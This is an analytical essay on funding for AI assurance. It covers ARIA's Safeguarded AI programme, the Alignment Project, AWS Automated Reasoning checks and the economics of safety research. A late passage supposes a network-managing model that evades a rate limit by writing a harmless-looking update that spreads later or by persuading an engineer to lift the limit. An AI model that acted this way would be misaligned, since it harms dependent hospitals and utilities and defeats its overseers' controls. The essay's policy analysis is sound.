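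Suppose an AI system controls the valve of a reservoir, where the water must never rise above 10 metres. According to the world model, rain raises the level by at most 2 metres an hour, and the valve takes an hour to open. Once open, it releases water faster than rain can arrive. With the water at 7 metres, the AI proposes to keep the valve shut for another hour. The level could reach 9 metres in that hour and 11 by the time the valve opened, so the verifier rejects the plan and a simple backup controller opens the valve at once. With the water at 5 metres, the same plan is safe because the level can't pass 9 metres. The verifier checks only the plan, so nobody needs to know how the network produced it.

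The reservoir has a short specification and obeys simple physics. Even so, if a storm raises the water by 4 metres an hour, the reservoir may overflow although the proof is correct. For an AI system that negotiates contracts or advises patients, the world model would have to predict how people respond. Dalrymple and his colleagues partly anticipate this objection by allowing a world model to be incomplete if it covers every effect that matters for the specification, preferably with worst-case assumptions where it is uncertain. But someone must know which effects matter, and worst-case assumptions about human behaviour might rule out almost everything the system could do.

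Developers also have to accept the restriction. A reservoir operator may be willing to wait for a proof before changing a valve, but a company selling a general assistant would lose customers to less restricted competitors if its assistant could act only where someone had built a world model. The proposal needs either a regulator or an agreement among developers to hold all of them to the same rule. Aircraft makers, for example, can afford to produce safety evidence because their rivals must produce it too.

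### How ARIA changed its mind

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, put the proposal into practice through a programme called Safeguarded AI and appointed Dalrymple to direct it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, for example in balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped that such demonstrations would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" like the reservoir's verifier.

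ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning this would require. Applications were due on 1 October 2025, for work in 2026 and 2027 (ARIA, 2025). ARIA then cancelled the selection. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted would soon arrive "by default". He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

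By May 2026 Nora Ammann was directing the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that the £18 million went to mathematical tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In autumn 2026 it was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while another team attacked the results. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a verified firewall to protect equipment such as power grids and water systems.

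ARIA's programme set out to provide guarantees about AI systems, but it has moved much of its effort to using AI to prove ordinary software correct. This is a reasonable response to the growing risk of AI-assisted attacks, and the tools may later help with AI systems too. But start-ups and AI laboratories were already investing in proofs about software, so the change leaves less public money for guarantees about AI systems, which they were neglecting.

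ARIA still pays for theory about systems that contain neural networks, including research on certificates of stability. For a network that controls a power grid, a certificate might be a formula measuring how far the grid is from a stable state. If a checker proves that this measure falls after every control action until the grid is stable, then the controller stabilises the grid. Terminator used the same kind of argument to prove that a loop in a device driver stops. AI can search for the formula, and a small trusted program can check it. The competition's benchmark for this kind of stability uses a network with only 275 parameters.

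Under the categories used for earlier payers, the theory is foundational research, the software for storing and checking proofs counts as tools, and the security projects mostly apply existing methods. Ammann expects most of the benefit to come from what others build after the programme ends in 2027, so work on theory and tools is open source or permissively licensed by default.

### The Alignment Project and other payers

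The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, pays more directly for research on AI systems themselves through a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund supports work on alignment, which means making a system reliably act as people intend. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. According to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the backers include the philanthropies Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Safe AI Fund, as well as Anthropic, AWS and ARIA. Grants of this size suit individual research groups, much as the National Science Foundation's did in the early days of program proof.

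OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft also joined in February 2026. The laboratories employ their own safety researchers, so they spend more on safety research than they give. Their gifts are still a better measure than their total spending of how willing they are to pay for research that rivals can use.

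At $1.30 to the pound, the first round was worth about $35 million. Investors had put nearly twenty times as much into the proof start-ups Axiom, Harmonic, &Truth and Pramaana.

The armed forces and science agencies that paid for the first provers also support neural network verification. The organisers of the 2026 competition thank the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the German Research Foundation and a DARPA programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which combines neural networks with logical methods. The companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing. Two of the competing tools need MATLAB, which MathWorks sells, so the company gains some customers when the field does well.

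### How Amazon checks a chatbot's answers

Customers can already buy one kind of formal check on AI. AWS put Automated Reasoning checks on general sale in August 2025. Suppose an employer wants to check what its chatbot tells staff about parental leave. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the procedure:

1. The employer uploads its staff handbook. The system extracts the rules and translates them into logic. A rule that full-time employees qualify after more than 12 months becomes:

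```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

2. A report links each rule to the sentences it came from, so that someone who knows the handbook can look for mistakes. The employer then tries out sample questions and corrects the rules.
3. A full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether she can take leave, and the chatbot says yes. Several language models independently translate the exchange into two facts, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. If too few of the translations agree, the system reports that the exchange is ambiguous.
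4. An SMT solver checks whether the claim could be false when the rule and the facts are true. It can't, so the answer is valid. If the chatbot had said no, the solver would have found a contradiction with the rule.

Now suppose the employee works part-time and the chatbot still says yes. The rule covers certain full-time staff but doesn't exclude everyone else. The solver can neither prove nor refute the answer, so the system reports that it might be true or false. A person reading the handbook might never notice this gap. An employer who meant to exclude part-time staff has to add a rule for them.

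The check covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he may hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The system may return a result of valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The check doesn't detect attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and it reports problems without blocking the answer, so the customer's software has to handle them. AWS warns that the method needs precise rules and does not suit subjective decisions.

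AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct answers. An error rate of 1% would mean 10,000 mistakes in a million answers. As with Pramaana's tax answers, most mistakes probably come from the translation or the rules. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes tools AWS has since added to help customers improve their rules with less manual work.

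AWS charges for every check, whatever the result. An employer has good reason to pay, because it would have to deal with an employee who had planned a year around a wrong answer. But the checks only provide evidence about individual answers, so a chatbot that passed all of them could still damage the payroll if the employer let it edit the records.

### Will customers pay for deep assurance?

The UK government made a commercial case for alignment when it launched the Alignment Project in 2025. It described trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and said that solving alignment would remove it. Ammann makes a related argument that, without better assurance, society will suffer security incidents it fails to prevent and miss out on useful applications that nobody dares to adopt. If they are right, developers of untrustworthy systems are losing sales and have a reason to pay for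 the remedy.

Dalrymple's decision to cancel the £18 million award is another reason for confidence in the market. In ARIA's interview he said that AI companies were eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and that ARIA's open tools could provide such tasks. But he expected companies to supply only models that are good at writing proofs, which they can sell to programmers, and not the theory and tools. ARIA increased its spending on those.

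Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, gave the opposing view in the UK government's announcement. He called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time and said that progress was too slow. His institute funds research in this field, so he has a reason to say that it needs money. Still, if trust were worth as much to developers as the same announcement suggests, they would have less need of a government fund. Ammann also worries that society may treat the harms of AI-driven research as externalities, leaving them to fall on people outside the transaction.

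These arguments concern different failures. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the buyer sees the failure, whether the payer bears the loss, whether anyone can specify the goal, and whether the payer can keep the benefit.

### An agent that corrupts a customer's records

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI agent that keeps customer records for 500 wholesalers, each paying $40,000 a year. The agent merges the records of two customers called J. Smith, and one starts receiving the other's bills.

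The buyer will probably see this failure within weeks, because the wrong Mr Smith will complain. Some errors, such as a wrong tax code, can go unnoticed until an audit, but the records remain available for inspection.

The wholesaler bears the loss first, and the seller bears part of it soon after. If word spreads and a tenth of the wholesalers cancel, the seller loses $2 million a year, so it has a reason to prevent the next error even if its contracts exclude compensation.

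Much of the goal is easy to specify. The agent must not merge customers with different tax numbers or delete an unpaid bill, and a merge must not change the total owed. An ordinary program can enforce these rules each time the agent tries to save a change, and engineers could prove that program correct with existing tools. The seller also keeps most of the benefit, since the safeguard belongs to its product and customers can see it working.

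Companies that want reliable agents will therefore probably spend money on safeguards of this kind, along with backups, limits on what the agent may change and thorough testing. None of these requires the seller to find out why the agent confused the two customers. If a $50,000 program blocks nearly all bad changes, a $5 million study of the model's reasoning could prevent little further loss. Most of the money would go to applying existing methods, and some to better tools.

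Commercial demand could finance deeper research where no simple program can recognise a mistake. A law firm that asks an agent for advice on a merger, for example, can't check the result by adding up totals. If such customers refuse to buy until they know when a model's judgement is reliable, developers will have to study the model itself. This is the most plausible way for ordinary customers to fund such research, although a firm may find it cheaper to have a lawyer review the advice.

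### A model that fails rarely and catastrophically

Suppose a model manages computer networks for thousands of companies. It works well for years, but under a rare combination of conditions it would shut all the networks down at once, including those of hospitals and power companies.

Until a fault like this caused a failure, a developer whose model had it could show buyers the same record as a developer whose model did not. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million tasks needs about three million tasks without a failure. Even that result means little if the dangerous conditions never arise in the tests. BEAVER would not help either, because in its toxicity tests it did not follow up responses with a probability below one in a thousand.

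If an AI system failed, its developer would bear only part of the loss. Suppose that the company is worth $50 billion, that the failure would cost society $1 trillion, and that $2 billion of research would reduce the chance of failure by one percentage point. The research would cut society's expected losses by $10 billion. But the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected saving is only $500 million, less than the research costs, and they would not fund it. Liability law can't close this gap by itself, because a court can't collect more than the company and its insurers have.

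Part of the goal can be specified. A rule might forbid the model to change more than 1% of the machines in a day, and a separate program could enforce it. Customers might well pay for that protection, since it also limits ordinary mistakes. But the model might still cause a disaster in other ways, such as by writing a harmless-looking update that spreads later or persuading an engineer to lift the limit. Ruling out every such possibility would require a general specification of safe behavior, which nobody has.

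Anyone who invented a method for showing why a model will behave safely in untested conditions would also find it hard to keep the benefit, because of the problem Arrow described. Buyers couldn't judge the method by its results while it stayed secret, since a model could behave well for years with or without it. Once the method was published, competitors could copy it.
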